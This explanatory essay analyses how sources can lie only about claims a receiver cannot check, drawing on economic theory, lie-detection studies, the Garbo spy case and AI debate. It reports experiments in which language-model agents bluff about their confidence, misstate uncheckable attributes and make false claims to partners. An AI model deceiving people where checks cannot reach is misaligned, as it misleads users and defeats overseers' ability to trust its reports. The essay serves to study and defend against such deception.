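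Milgrom points out that this depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A lender that has time to read only three of the valuer's ten comparable sales should likewise assume that the other seven are no more favourable than the least favourable of the three.

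Both theories apply to the selective misreporter. Its reports on checkable houses are honest because they can be verified, while its reports on the others are cheap talk. The suspicion that forces Milgrom's salesman to disclose has no effect on those other reports, because it depends on honest sellers being able to prove their claims. If no valuer can prove what an unsold house is worth, a lack of proof is not evidence for or against any of them.

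Claims can also be partly verifiable. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) describes the two theories as extremes of a range. Between them, the sender's findings rule out some messages but leave a choice among others, and earlier work had shown that full disclosure can then fail. Escudé recovers a version of full disclosure in a model where the sender secretly chooses what to investigate. If the sender can prove at least some news better than the receiver's starting belief, then in equilibrium the receiver learns everything the sender found. But the sender still influences the receiver by choosing not to learn some things. For example, a valuer who can't lie about the roof can choose not to inspect it, and a probe would find no false statement.

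### Building credibility in order to spend it

In the simplest form of these theories, the sender and receiver meet only once. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers repeated dealings in which the receiver is unsure of the sender's motives. A sender becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so a badly motivated sender has a reason to tell the truth for a while. Sobel describes when such a sender then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

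A good record on checked answers can therefore come from honesty or from an attempt to build trust for a later lie. A sender who tells that lie normally loses its reputation if the receiver later verifies the claim. A selective misreporter avoids this loss by telling the truth where claims can be checked and lying only where they cannot. Because no lie ever appears on its record, it can continue indefinitely.

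A source with imperfect information can sometimes get away with lying even when its answers can be checked, because a false answer could be an honest mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's theory to such sources, including company insiders and financial commentators, and found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

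Noise can make an opportunist much harder to catch. Suppose honest advisers are always right and an opportunist lies 10% of the time. The receiver will catch the opportunist after ten checks on average. Now suppose honest advisers are wrong 20% of the time and the opportunist 30%. Starting from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of honesty, the receiver would typically need about 200 checks to reach odds of 99 to 1 against. Enough checks will expose the opportunist if its error rate stays at 30%, but Benabou and Laroque's opportunists can lie less when their reputation is in danger.

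*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei 2020) shows that a source can mislead people even when they can see its complete record. A sender advises a long series of receivers, who each see every earlier recommendation and whether it was correct. In the basic model, every type of sender would gain by misleading a trusting receiver, but some types find lying more unpleasant than others, and only the sender knows its own type. Pei constructs equilibria in which every type sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth while receivers are still learning about the sender. Because even the type most reluctant to lie does so occasionally, a lie doesn't reveal that the sender is one of the less reluctant types. Those types can therefore damage their reputation by lying and later rebuild it.

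### What an informed receiver still loses

The receiver that has seen ten passed checks correctly thinks there is about a 25% chance that the valuer is selective. If selective valuers add $20,000 to unsold houses, the receiver can subtract a quarter of that, or $5,000, from every valuation of an unsold house. Its estimates will then be right on average across many valuers, if we ignore the little that each report reveals about the valuer's type. But it will undervalue the honest valuers' houses by $5,000 and overvalue the selective valuers' houses by $15,000. Owners of honestly valued houses will get smaller loans because other valuers are dishonest.

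Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured a loss of this kind. In their game, a user has a series of tasks and can do each one herself or pay a fee to delegate it to an AI agent. Delegating is cheaper, but the agent may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one wants only to collect fees, which it gets whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. She sees how it performs only on tasks she delegates, so its reports influence what she gets to check.

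Arghal and colleagues solved the game for two rounds and proved that honest reporting by the strategic agent is never an equilibrium when its report affects what it earns. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. The agent would then lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff.

How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. In the usual case, where the user delegates only after a confident report, an agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would lose the user's trust but a success would keep it, a sufficiently patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and more often the more the user trusts it. Making that agent still more patient changes how often the user forgives a failure but doesn't reduce the bluffing. An agent can also understate its confidence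 so that the user does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. In equilibrium, this happens only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then had a large language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task, so any false report came from incentives, not poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, the model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task were equally common, a confident report would come from an easy task only about 64% of the time. In situations where the theory predicts that the agent will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It appeared to underestimate both how readily the user would delegate and how secure its reputation was.

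The pattern persisted when the model had to judge its own chances on real multiple-choice mathematics questions. It was overconfident by 10 percentage points when asked directly and by 19 in the game. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with the gap in average confidence between the two falling from 29 points to 14.

A user who took the reports from the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Arghal and colleagues found that a user who knew the agent's reporting rule and responded as well as possible would recover only 29% of that loss. The other 71%, nearly half of the possible gains, cannot be recovered because the reports no longer contain the information needed. The unrecoverable share of the loss was 59% where users had little trust in the agent's honesty and 95% where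 they had a lot.

Knowing the rule can even hurt a user who is wrong about the population of agents. When all the agents were strategic but more than about 73% of them were able, the trusting user did better than a sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs, who turned down too much good help. The results show that a model can estimate its chances correctly and still misreport them when its payoff depends on being chosen. They come from a simulated user and a model playing a short game with explicit payoffs, so they don't measure how often AI agents bluff in ordinary use.

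The agent in this game still takes a risk when it bluffs, because delegation reveals whether it succeeded. It relies on chance to disguise the lie, as Benabou and Laroque's opportunists do. A source that reliably knows what the receiver can check, and lies only about the rest, doesn't need chance to hide its lies.

### Telling an expert from a quack

A receiver may hope to do better by comparing two sources. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) describes a judge who has to choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both want to be chosen. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has her own rough estimate, which can be off by up to a known amount ε, and she rejects any answer further than ε from it.

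Hörner and Onuchic find that in the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth. The quack, who can't know the right answer, gives each answer as often as it is true. If the quack's answer is too far from the judge's estimate, she knows who the expert is. If the quack is lucky and both answers are close enough, the evidence is equally likely whichever speaker is the expert. The likelihood ratio is again 1, and the judge can do no better than guess.

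Suppose house prices are evenly spread between $200,000 and $400,000, and the lender has figures from two valuers, only one of whom has inspected the house.

| Largest error in the lender's own estimate | Chance of identifying the real valuer for certain | Chance of choosing the real valuer |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 95% |
| $50,000 | 58% | 79% |
| $100,000 | 33% | 67% |

The judge also has to break ties by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. If she tossed a coin instead, the quack would choose moderate answers, which are more likely to be near her estimate. Favouring the extreme answer does not make her more likely to be wrong, because at that point she thinks the two speakers equally likely to be the expert. If she already trusts one speaker more than the other, that speaker gives safer answers when it is the quack.

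Hörner and Onuchic apply the model to people who compare answers from two chatbots, one with access to the relevant information and one without. They find that the informed chatbot has no reason to slant its answers towards what the evaluator expects, but that a more elaborate debate between the two cannot improve the evaluator's chances as long as she has to pick one of them. The model also has many other equilibria, including one in which neither chatbot conveys any information, so the result shows what comparison can achieve but does not guarantee it.

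A quack is easier to catch than a selective misreporter because it doesn't know the truth and can't see the receiver's estimate, so it sometimes gives an answer she can rule out. A selective misreporter knows the right answer to every question she can check, and gives it. Better background knowledge helps her against such a source only by letting her check more claims, and a source that notices this can move its false reports to the claims she still can't check.

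## Evidence that sources misreport where checks are weak

A receiver can't tell when a source that misreports selectively is deceiving it, so evidence about such sources has to come from people who know more than the receiver did. Experimenters know who is lying because they assigned the lies, people running simulations have a record of the truth, and intelligence services open their archives after a war. In each case, it matters whether the source knew which claims the receiver could check, whether it misreported less on those claims, and by how much.

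### What liars leave out of their statements

Psychologists who study police interviews point out that a liar needs details to sound convincing, but each detail may give the investigator something to check. The liar can avoid this risk by offering details that nobody can check. For example, a suspect with a false alibi might describe the wet grass in a park but not name anyone who was there.

*Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, 2014) tested the verifiability approach, which judges a statement by how many checkable details it contains. In the study, 38 people wrote true or false statements about what they had done in a recent half hour. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones. Counting only the checkable details classified 79% of the writers correctly, compared with 63% when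 all details were counted.

In *The verifiability approach* (2014), the same researchers tested what happens when suspects know about the method. They collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and told half of them beforehand that an investigator would look for checkable details. The warning led truth tellers, but not liars, to include more of these details, which made the liars easier to detect. Most other lie-detection methods work less well once the suspect understands them.

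In *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions and then repeated the warned half of that experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam. The liars stole an exam from a university mailbox and copied it, while the truth tellers went about their normal business on campus. Everyone then wrote an innocent account of the last fifteen minutes. A detail counted as checkable if an identifiable person had taken part or watched, or if something such as a card payment or a security camera could have recorded it.

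The last column of the table gives the effect size d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group.

| Details per statement | Truth tellers | Liars | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, original study | 17.9 | 7.0 | 1.14 |
| Checkable, replication | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Uncheckable, replication | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All details, replication | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

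Verschuere and colleagues confirmed the main prediction, but the effect was less than half the original size. For a randomly chosen truth teller and liar, the truth teller would have more checkable details about 64% of the time in the replication, compared with about 79% in the original. Even the smaller effect is uncertain, because the plausible range for the effect size d includes zero once one truthful statement with 43 checkable details is removed.

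An effect of this size is weak evidence about any one suspect. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 25% chance that a suspect is lying. If the counts followed normal distributions with d = 0.5, a count below the midpoint between the two averages would raise that chance to about 33%, and a count above the midpoint would lower it to about 18%.

Still, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 rather than 1, so the statement helps separate liars from truth tellers. It helps because suspects choose what to mention, and honest people mention checkable things. The valuer has no such choice when the lender asks about a particular house that has sold.

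### Whether checkability explains the difference

Liars in the replication may have said less about everything. They gave 48% fewer checkable details than truth tellers and 22% fewer uncheckable ones, although the second difference could easily be due to chance. The total number of details separated the groups better than the checkable details alone. Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern in the study they were repeating, where the total had an effect size (d) of 1.56. They therefore question whether investigators gain anything by sorting details into checkable and uncheckable.

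Two meta-analyses found that liars give fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found a d of 0.49 for the number of checkable details, based on 28 estimates, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 0.74. It found an effect of the same size for the proportion of details that were checkable. Shorter statements alone would not change that proportion, so checkability does seem to matter. The review found no evidence that liars add uncheckable details to make up for the missing ones. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues) combined 20 estimates covering 1,532 people and found a similar effect of 0.42, which varied with whether people had received the warning and whether the statement described an event.

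Verschuere and colleagues cite effects that vary widely between studies, from about zero in one on faked post-traumatic stress to 1.22 in one on insurance claims. They also cite a review of 13 published reports, all co-authored by at least one of the method's three inventors. They believe their replication may be the first by a fully independent team, though Verschuere had long worked with two of the inventors.

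The volunteers may not have behaved like real suspects. Everyone in the replication had heard that the interviewer would check the details, but only 46% thought this was likely. The effect was somewhat larger among those who believed it, at 0.64, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Real suspects have more reason to expect a check, which might strengthen the effect. They also have more reason to try to seem credible, and the 2021 review found a smaller effect in studies that gave people an incentive to do so.

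Honest people can also fail the test. A guide for interviewers from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that truth tellers may not know how a phone or camera has recorded their movements. It adds that confirming some details doesn't show whether an account is true. If a suspect says a friend was at a party, the investigator can confirm that the friend exists without learning whether either of them was there.

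These studies show that liars pay some attention to what others can check, which a source must do to misreport selectively. They don't show how often liars' checkable and uncheckable details are false. To test for selective misreporting, researchers would have to compare those two rates.

### Check questions that workers recognise

Companies that pay many people online to label images or text use a test much like the lender's. They hide questions with known answers, called gold questions, among the real ones and judge each worker by the results.

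Suppose a company hides ten gold questions in a batch of a hundred. If workers recognised them and got 95% of them right but only 70% of the others, the company would estimate their accuracy at 95%, when their accuracy across the whole batch was 72.5%.

Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who cooperate can learn to recognise gold questions, which would let them be careful only on those questions. *An Analysis of Crowdsourcing Data Quality over Time* (2023), which describes researchers' long use of Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, reports that workers in general have also become more familiar with such tests.

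But Checco and colleagues found that workers who knew which questions were likely to be gold questions, the ones used as checks, spent more time on them without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of the work went up. A company would still have overestimated these workers somewhat if the extra time made their gold answers better than the rest.

Checks can be useful even when workers recognise them. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several recommended ways to improve the work of people drawing boxes around objects in images. Workers were less accurate on images that needed more effort. The only method that improved quality was showing workers which questions had known answers ("gold" questions) and giving them regular feedback on their accuracy.

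Both results concern effort. A worker who gives a poor answer saves a little time, but usually doesn't care which answer the company believes. A valuer who earns $500 for each inflated figure wants the company to believe it, so the workers' behaviour is only limited reassurance about the valuer.

### True reports in the service of a later lie

Juan Pujol García, a Catalan businessman who became a spy in the Second World War, cared a great deal about what the receivers of his reports believed. German intelligence took him for its own agent in Britain, but he was working for MI5, the British security service, which code-named him Garbo. According to MI5, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, convinced the Germans that he had a network of twenty-eight sub-agents, all of them fictional.

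MI5 had to approve everything the network reported and keep the lives of its many invented agents consistent. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the Germans trusted the network completely by 1944. That January, they told Pujol they believed the Allies were preparing a large-scale invasion of Europe. The Allies were about to use the network in Operation Fortitude, a plan to make the Germans expect the landing at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy.

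To protect Garbo's credibility, MI5 let him warn the Germans of the Normandy landings shortly before they began on 6 June. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo*, which reproduces one of his messages from the National Archives, explains that MI5 timed the warning so that it would make no military difference. On 9 June, Garbo told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack was still to come at the Pas-de-Calais.

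Garbo's warning of the landings was true, and the Germans could confirm it within hours. But it was almost useless as a test of his loyalty, because a loyal agent with slow communications might have sent the same message at the same time. A receiver should therefore consider how much a disloyal source would lose by sending a true report. A week's notice of the landings would have been much stronger evidence of loyalty, because MI5 would hardly have allowed Garbo to give it.

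Garbo built credibility over time and then used it to deceive, as in Sobel's theory. This is related to selective misreporting but not the same. His most important lie was that a second invasion would come. The Germans could see it was false once none came, but they only had to believe it long enough for it to influence where they kept their forces. Garbo also relied on claims that the Germans had little chance of checking, since his whole network was invented. His case shows that a capable source can plan its true reports around what the receiver will find out. It doesn't show how common this is, because historians remember Garbo for his success.

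### Language models that know what can be checked

The most direct comparison of checkable and uncheckable claims comes from MixTalk, a game for language models. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) designed it to fall between cheap talk and disclosure games.

One model, the sender, plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows the true values of twelve attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Six of the attributes are checkable. In the used-car version, for example, the service record can be checked but the comfort of the ride can't. The sender decides which attributes to mention and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. A second model, the receiver, reads the message, makes a few checks and estimates all twelve values. A larger version has twenty-four attributes, half of them checkable.

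The sender knows which attributes the receiver can check, what each check costs and how many checks the receiver can make (two to four in the smaller version). If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its entire reward for persuasion in that round. Some checks are noisy and carry no such risk. Each claim also carries a small penalty, so even an honest sender has a reason to leave some attributes out.

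If the receiver checks three of the six checkable attributes at random and every check is reliable, a sender with one false claim among the six has a 50% chance of being caught, and a sender with two has an 80% chance. With a 50% chance of being caught, a lie is worthwhile only if it would at least double the reward. A false claim about an uncheckable attribute carries no penalty, so a sender that understood the rules would usually lie only about those attributes.

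Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 rounds in each version. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far the sender's claims were from the truth, giving more weight to attributes that mattered more to the sender. They call misstatements of checkable attributes fabrication and misstatements of uncheckable ones exaggeration. The results for the smaller version were:

| Sender | Fabrication (checkable) | Exaggeration (uncheckable) | Omission |
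|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

One large misstatement of an important attribute can count for as much as several small ones, so the scores don't measure how often the sender lied. Omission is the weighted share of attributes that the sender didn't mention.

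Three of the five models misstated uncheckable attributes more than checkable ones. GPT-5-mini was the closest to a selective misreporter, with a score about five times as high for attributes the receiver couldn't check. Grok's score was about twice as high for those attributes, and Kimi's about one and a half times. Grok and Kimi also misstated checkable attributes a good deal, so a receiver that used its checks would sometimes have caught them. Gemini misstated checkable attributes slightly more in this version, but in the larger version it scored 0.07 for fabrication and 0.21 for exaggeration. Kimi's gap also widened in the larger version, to 0.20 and 0.40.

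GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, misstated nothing. Across both versions it averaged 0.46 as a sender, against 0.52 for Grok and Kimi and 0.45 for Gemini. A model could therefore score reasonably well without misstating anything, and misstatement didn't guarantee a reasonable score. Kimi did less well in the larger version, where receivers caught its fabrications more often.

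The gap between the two columns could have causes other than the checks. Senders gain from overstating some attributes, but for the rest they do best if the receiver gets the value right. If more of the attributes worth overstating were uncheckable, exaggeration would be higher for uncheckable attributes even if the sender ignored the checks. A sender can also lower its fabrication score by not mentioning checkable attributes, and the omission score doesn't show whether the attributes it left out were checkable.

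Mahmud and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the checks and replaying the game, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When they removed all the checks, along with the cost of making claims, both fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When they let the receiver see the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned, fabrication almost disappeared. The sender then mentioned the favourable attributes and left out the others, although disclosure theory implies that the receiver should be suspicious of such omissions. The receiver's estimates were most accurate in this version and least accurate with no checks.

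These reruns are good evidence that Grok responded to what the receiver could check, because the same model behaved differently under different rules. But they involved only one pair of models, and the version without checks changed two rules at once. They also show that stronger checks can lead a source to leave statements out instead of making false ones.

The instructions told the sender to maximise its payoff through persuasion and fully described the checks and the penalty for lying. The results therefore don't show whether the models would look for unchecked claims on their own. Stronger models have since replaced all five. A more capable sender might judge the risks better and so come closer to the selective pattern, or its training might make it less willing to lie at all.

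### False claims where a check was available

Newer models have also misled others when they had private information. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained over a price when one or both sides lacked information about the other. A language model rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. In the one-sided cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.04 as a seller and 1.01 as a buyer, and all five models scored well below neutral. They rarely lied outright, and more often made misleading claims or withheld useful information. In one round, though, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated the lowest price it could accept by about a dollar. The ratings don't compare checkable claims with uncheckable ones, so they don't show whether checks would have reduced the deception.

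Making claims verifiable doesn't always help. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had language models act as experts who could cheat their customers in markets with hidden information. Fraud persisted in many of these markets, though lower prices partly made up for it. Verifiability reduced the harm in some conditions, but its effect depended heavily on the other rules of the market. In similar experiments with people, verifiability had consistently either helped or made no difference.

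A simulation of competing businesses provides the clearest case of models making false claims despite available checks. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents that each ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agents used thirteen models, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers compared factual claims in the emails with the simulator's records.

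Most of the false claims were about events that had supposedly already happened, with 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of products. The agents could have checked every payment claim with a banking tool that listed recent transactions. For 73% of these false payment claims, the sender had looked at its transactions within the previous simulated day. No tool could check the transfer claims, but the sender had usually been a party to the supposed transfer and could have kept notes.

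The larger number of false payment claims doesn't mean that agents lied more where checks existed. They may have written about payments more often, and the researchers' method may have detected false payment claims more easily. Li and colleagues also looked at whether senders had checked their own claims, which is different from whether they expected the recipient to check. Of the claims made right after a relevant check, 44% were false, compared with 29% of the others. After adjusting for the type of claim and the model, that difference could be due to chance.

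Carelessness or poor record-keeping over a long simulation would explain much of this. Reasoning was available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and the main analysis found no confirmed intention to mislead in any of them. Repeating the analysis with two other models as judges produced only a handful of cases. However, the judges saw summaries of the agents' reasoning, which could have left out an intention to mislead. The main analysis also found 69 other emails that had looked acceptable until the reasoning showed that the sender knew it was misrepresenting something.

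An agent that makes false claims about payments its partner can look up is doing a poor job of limiting its misreporting to things the partner can't easily check, whatever its motive. A partner that compared the claims with its own transactions would have a good chance of noticing the errors, and could then reasonably trust the agent's claims about product transfers less.

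## Remedies that make selective misreporting harder

To misreport selectively, a source has to know which claims the receiver can check, keep its false answers from clashing with its true ones, and gain more from lying than it risks. The receiver can try to remove any of these conditions.

### Hiding which claims the receiver can check

The lender can try to hide which houses it has prices for. Suppose the valuer mistakes a checkable house for an uncheckable one 5% of the time, and lies about every house it thinks the lender can't check. Each probe then has a 5% chance of catching a lie, and fifty probes have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of catching at least one. If the valuer lies about only 30% of the houses it thinks are uncheckable, those chances fall to 1.5% and 53%.

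Instead of waiting for the valuer to slip, the lender could pay for an independent survey of a house that isn't for sale and keep the result secret. The valuer would always assume that such a house couldn't be checked, so a valuer who misreports 30% of uncheckable houses would go undetected across ten secret surveys only 2.8% of the time. At $450 each, the price of an exact check in the earlier example, the ten surveys would cost $4,500.

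Surveys are harder to keep secret once the lender acts on their results. If the lender confronts the valuer over a surveyed house, the valuer learns that the lender surveys houses of that kind. A valuer who suspects secret surveys can also lie only about matters that no survey could settle, such as what a house would have sold for thirty years ago.

Police interviewers use a similar method, known as the strategic use of evidence. An investigator who has a recording of the suspect in a shop reveals it only after the suspect has given an account and answered questions about where they were. A guilty suspect who doesn't know about the recording may deny having been in the shop, while an innocent customer has less reason to. Hartwig explains in her doctoral thesis that liars and truth tellers adopt different strategies, so their statements differ in how well they fit the evidence.

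In *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) had 116 observers judge suspects whose interviewers had disclosed the evidence either early or late. With late disclosure, the observers recognised 67.6% of the liars and 53.6% of the truth tellers. At those rates, a verdict of "lying" would raise a 25% suspicion that a suspect was lying only to about 33%. Police recruits who used the technique in their own interviews recognised 85.7% of liars and 85% of truth tellers, so their verdict would raise the same suspicion to about 66%. Recruits who relied on their ordinary skills were right 56.1% of the time.

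Investigators can also reveal the evidence in steps. Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, compared this with early and late disclosure and found that it brought out strong signs of deception. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often under late or gradual disclosure than under early disclosure, but it also found signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects. The benefit seems to come from exposing contradictions, since in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024), the timing made no difference to how much new information suspects gave.

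According to *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions*, guilty suspects tend to withhold what they think the interviewer doesn't know, and become more forthcoming the more evidence they think the interviewer has. A lender should therefore let the valuer underestimate what it can check if it wants to catch dishonesty, or overestimate it if it mainly wants honest figures.

### Random audits with penalties

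Suppose the lender announces that it will pay for surveys of a randomly chosen share p of all the houses, whether or not they are for sale. The valuer gains g from a lie that goes undetected. If an audit exposes the lie, the valuer loses that gain and pays a penalty F. On average, a lie is worth (1 − p)g − pF, which falls to zero when

p = g / (g + F)

If the penalty for lying is nine times the gain, lying becomes unprofitable once the lender audits a tenth of the valuations. A valuer who gains $500 from each undetected inflated figure would need to face a penalty of $4,500 for each one caught.

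The lender can audit fewer valuations if it raises the penalty. A penalty of 90 would reduce the share it has to audit to about 1.1%. But the penalty can't exceed what the valuer has to lose, and if the lender can only withhold a $400 fee, it has to audit 56% of the valuations.

Audits also make mistakes. If an audit detects a lie with probability q and wrongly accuses an honest valuer with probability f, the share becomes

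p = g / ( q(g + F) − fF )

With q = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the lender must audit 24% of the valuations instead of 10%. An honest valuer then pays undeserved penalties averaging 0.22 times the gain from lying, or $110 per valuation if that gain is $500. Honest valuers may respond by raising their fees or finding another client.

No penalty deters a lie about a claim the lender never audits. To deter a lie, the penalty must be 9 times the gain if the lender audits 10% of such claims, 99 times at 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. The valuer will consider the chance of an audit for each kind of house, so the lender's average audit rate can mislead it. If half the houses are flats and half are farmhouses, and the lender audits 20% of the flats but can't get anyone to survey a farmhouse, its average audit rate is 10%, but the valuer can inflate farmhouses without risk.

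### Checks that come later

Some claims that nobody can check today will be easy to check in a few years. The lender can record the valuations it receives for unsold houses and wait for some of the houses to sell. The valuer can't tell which valuations an unexpected sale will test. If 2% of these houses sell unexpectedly each year, there is an 87% chance that a sale will reveal at least one of a hundred inflated valuations within a year.

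A penalty imposed when the house is sold deters the valuer only if the valuer cares about it beforehand. Suppose the valuer keeps the gain from a lie in the meantime, and a penalty matters 10% less to them for every year of delay. A penalty of 9 then counts as 3.1 after ten years, 1.1 after twenty and 0.13 after forty. If the gain is 1, the penalty no longer deters the lie when the sale is much more than twenty years away, even if the sale is certain to happen. For a house that stays in one family for forty years, the penalty would have to be about 68 times the gain. A valuer who is about to retire may care even less.

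The lender could hold back part of the fee until the house sells. This would give a retired valuer something to lose, but the lender couldn't recover a bad loan that way. Events likewise disproved Garbo's claim about a second invasion only after it had served its purpose.

### Testing what a claim implies

When the lender can't check a claim directly, it may be able to check something the claim implies. For example, a house worth $400,000 should bring in a certain rent, and the lender may be able to find out what the tenant pays. Suppose a price estimate based on the rent is typically off by $20,000, which is a variance of 4. Adding the valuer's noise variance of 0.25 gives a total of 4.25, so the lender needs seventeen such comparisons to learn as much about bias as it would from one exact check.

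Even so, these comparisons concern the unsold houses themselves. If ρ is 0.5, the lender learns more about the bias on unsold houses from two of them than from any number of exact checks on sold houses. If ρ is 0.9, the lender needs nineteen comparisons.

The method fails if the link between the two claims is itself biased. Owners who never sell may let their houses cheaply to relatives, which would make an honest valuer appear to inflate values. The lender also has to get the rent figures from someone other than the valuer.

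One claim can have several consequences that the lender can test. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a language model's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is 30% and the checks err independently, a false claim passes four of them less than 1% of the time. The protocol also allows for the person's mistakes. If the person wrongly rejects a true claim in 5% of checks, four checks will reject about 19% of true claims.

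### Consistency tests

The receiver can also compare a source's answers with one another, which requires no outside facts. Suppose the lender asks for the value of two houses separately and then for the value of the pair. If the houses are worth 30 and 20, a valuer who adds 2 to every figure reports 32 and 22 for the houses and 52 for the pair. These answers are inconsistent because the two separate values add up to 54.

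A consistent falsehood passes this test. A valuer who adds 10% to everything reports 33, 22 and 55, which agree with one another. More questions about unsold houses won't reveal the inflation, because prices that are all multiplied by 1.1 still add up correctly and keep the same ratios.

To catch a selective misreporter, the lender has to compare the valuations of unsold houses with those of closely matching sold ones, like the identical neighbours in the earlier example. Noise typically makes two such valuations differ by about 0.7, so a gap of 2 in one pair would be suspicious, and the same gap in several pairs would be convincing. The valuer must then either inflate the valuations of sold houses too, where the lender can catch it, or stop inflating those of unsold ones.

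*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a consistency test for AI systems that argue against each other. When a system makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the system, which its opponent can question later. The copy has no record of where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. A dishonest system therefore has to either settle every detail in advance, which gives its opponent a fixed account to challenge, or risk contradicting itself.

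### Splitting a claim through debate

Debate breaks a claim that a judge can't check into smaller claims that the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it for AI systems in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Suppose a valuer tells a lender that a house is worth $400,000, and a rival valuer disagrees. The first valuer divides the figure into the land, the building and its condition, and the rival disputes the condition. The first says the roof is new, the rival says it is thirty years old, and the lender checks the roofer's invoice. If each round halves the part of the argument in dispute, twenty rounds can narrow a million steps to one.

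Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge may not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect. If the answer depends on every part of a problem, that number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the problem's size. The logarithm only doubles when the number of parts rises from a thousand to a million.

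However, perfect play requires unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. The honest debater says it has factors and defends a standard test that shows this. The dishonest debater says it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but reliably telling which would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, since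 a judge might see that the proof is much easier to check than the factors are to find. But they could build similar arguments, without such an obvious difference, for all the physics questions they had been studying.

The judge is in much the same position as the lender facing a selective misreporter. If one step in a thousand is false, a hundred random checks find it only 10% of the time, so a dishonest argument passes almost as often as an honest one. Here, though, the source doesn't need to know which of its claims is false. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments in which random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were.

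Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that a debater no longer has to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one, argues that its probability is too high or too low, and gets a reward if the direction is right. Suppose a dishonest prover hides one falsehood among ten claims and neither side can tell where it is. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess which claim's estimate is badly wrong, so it gets very little reward.

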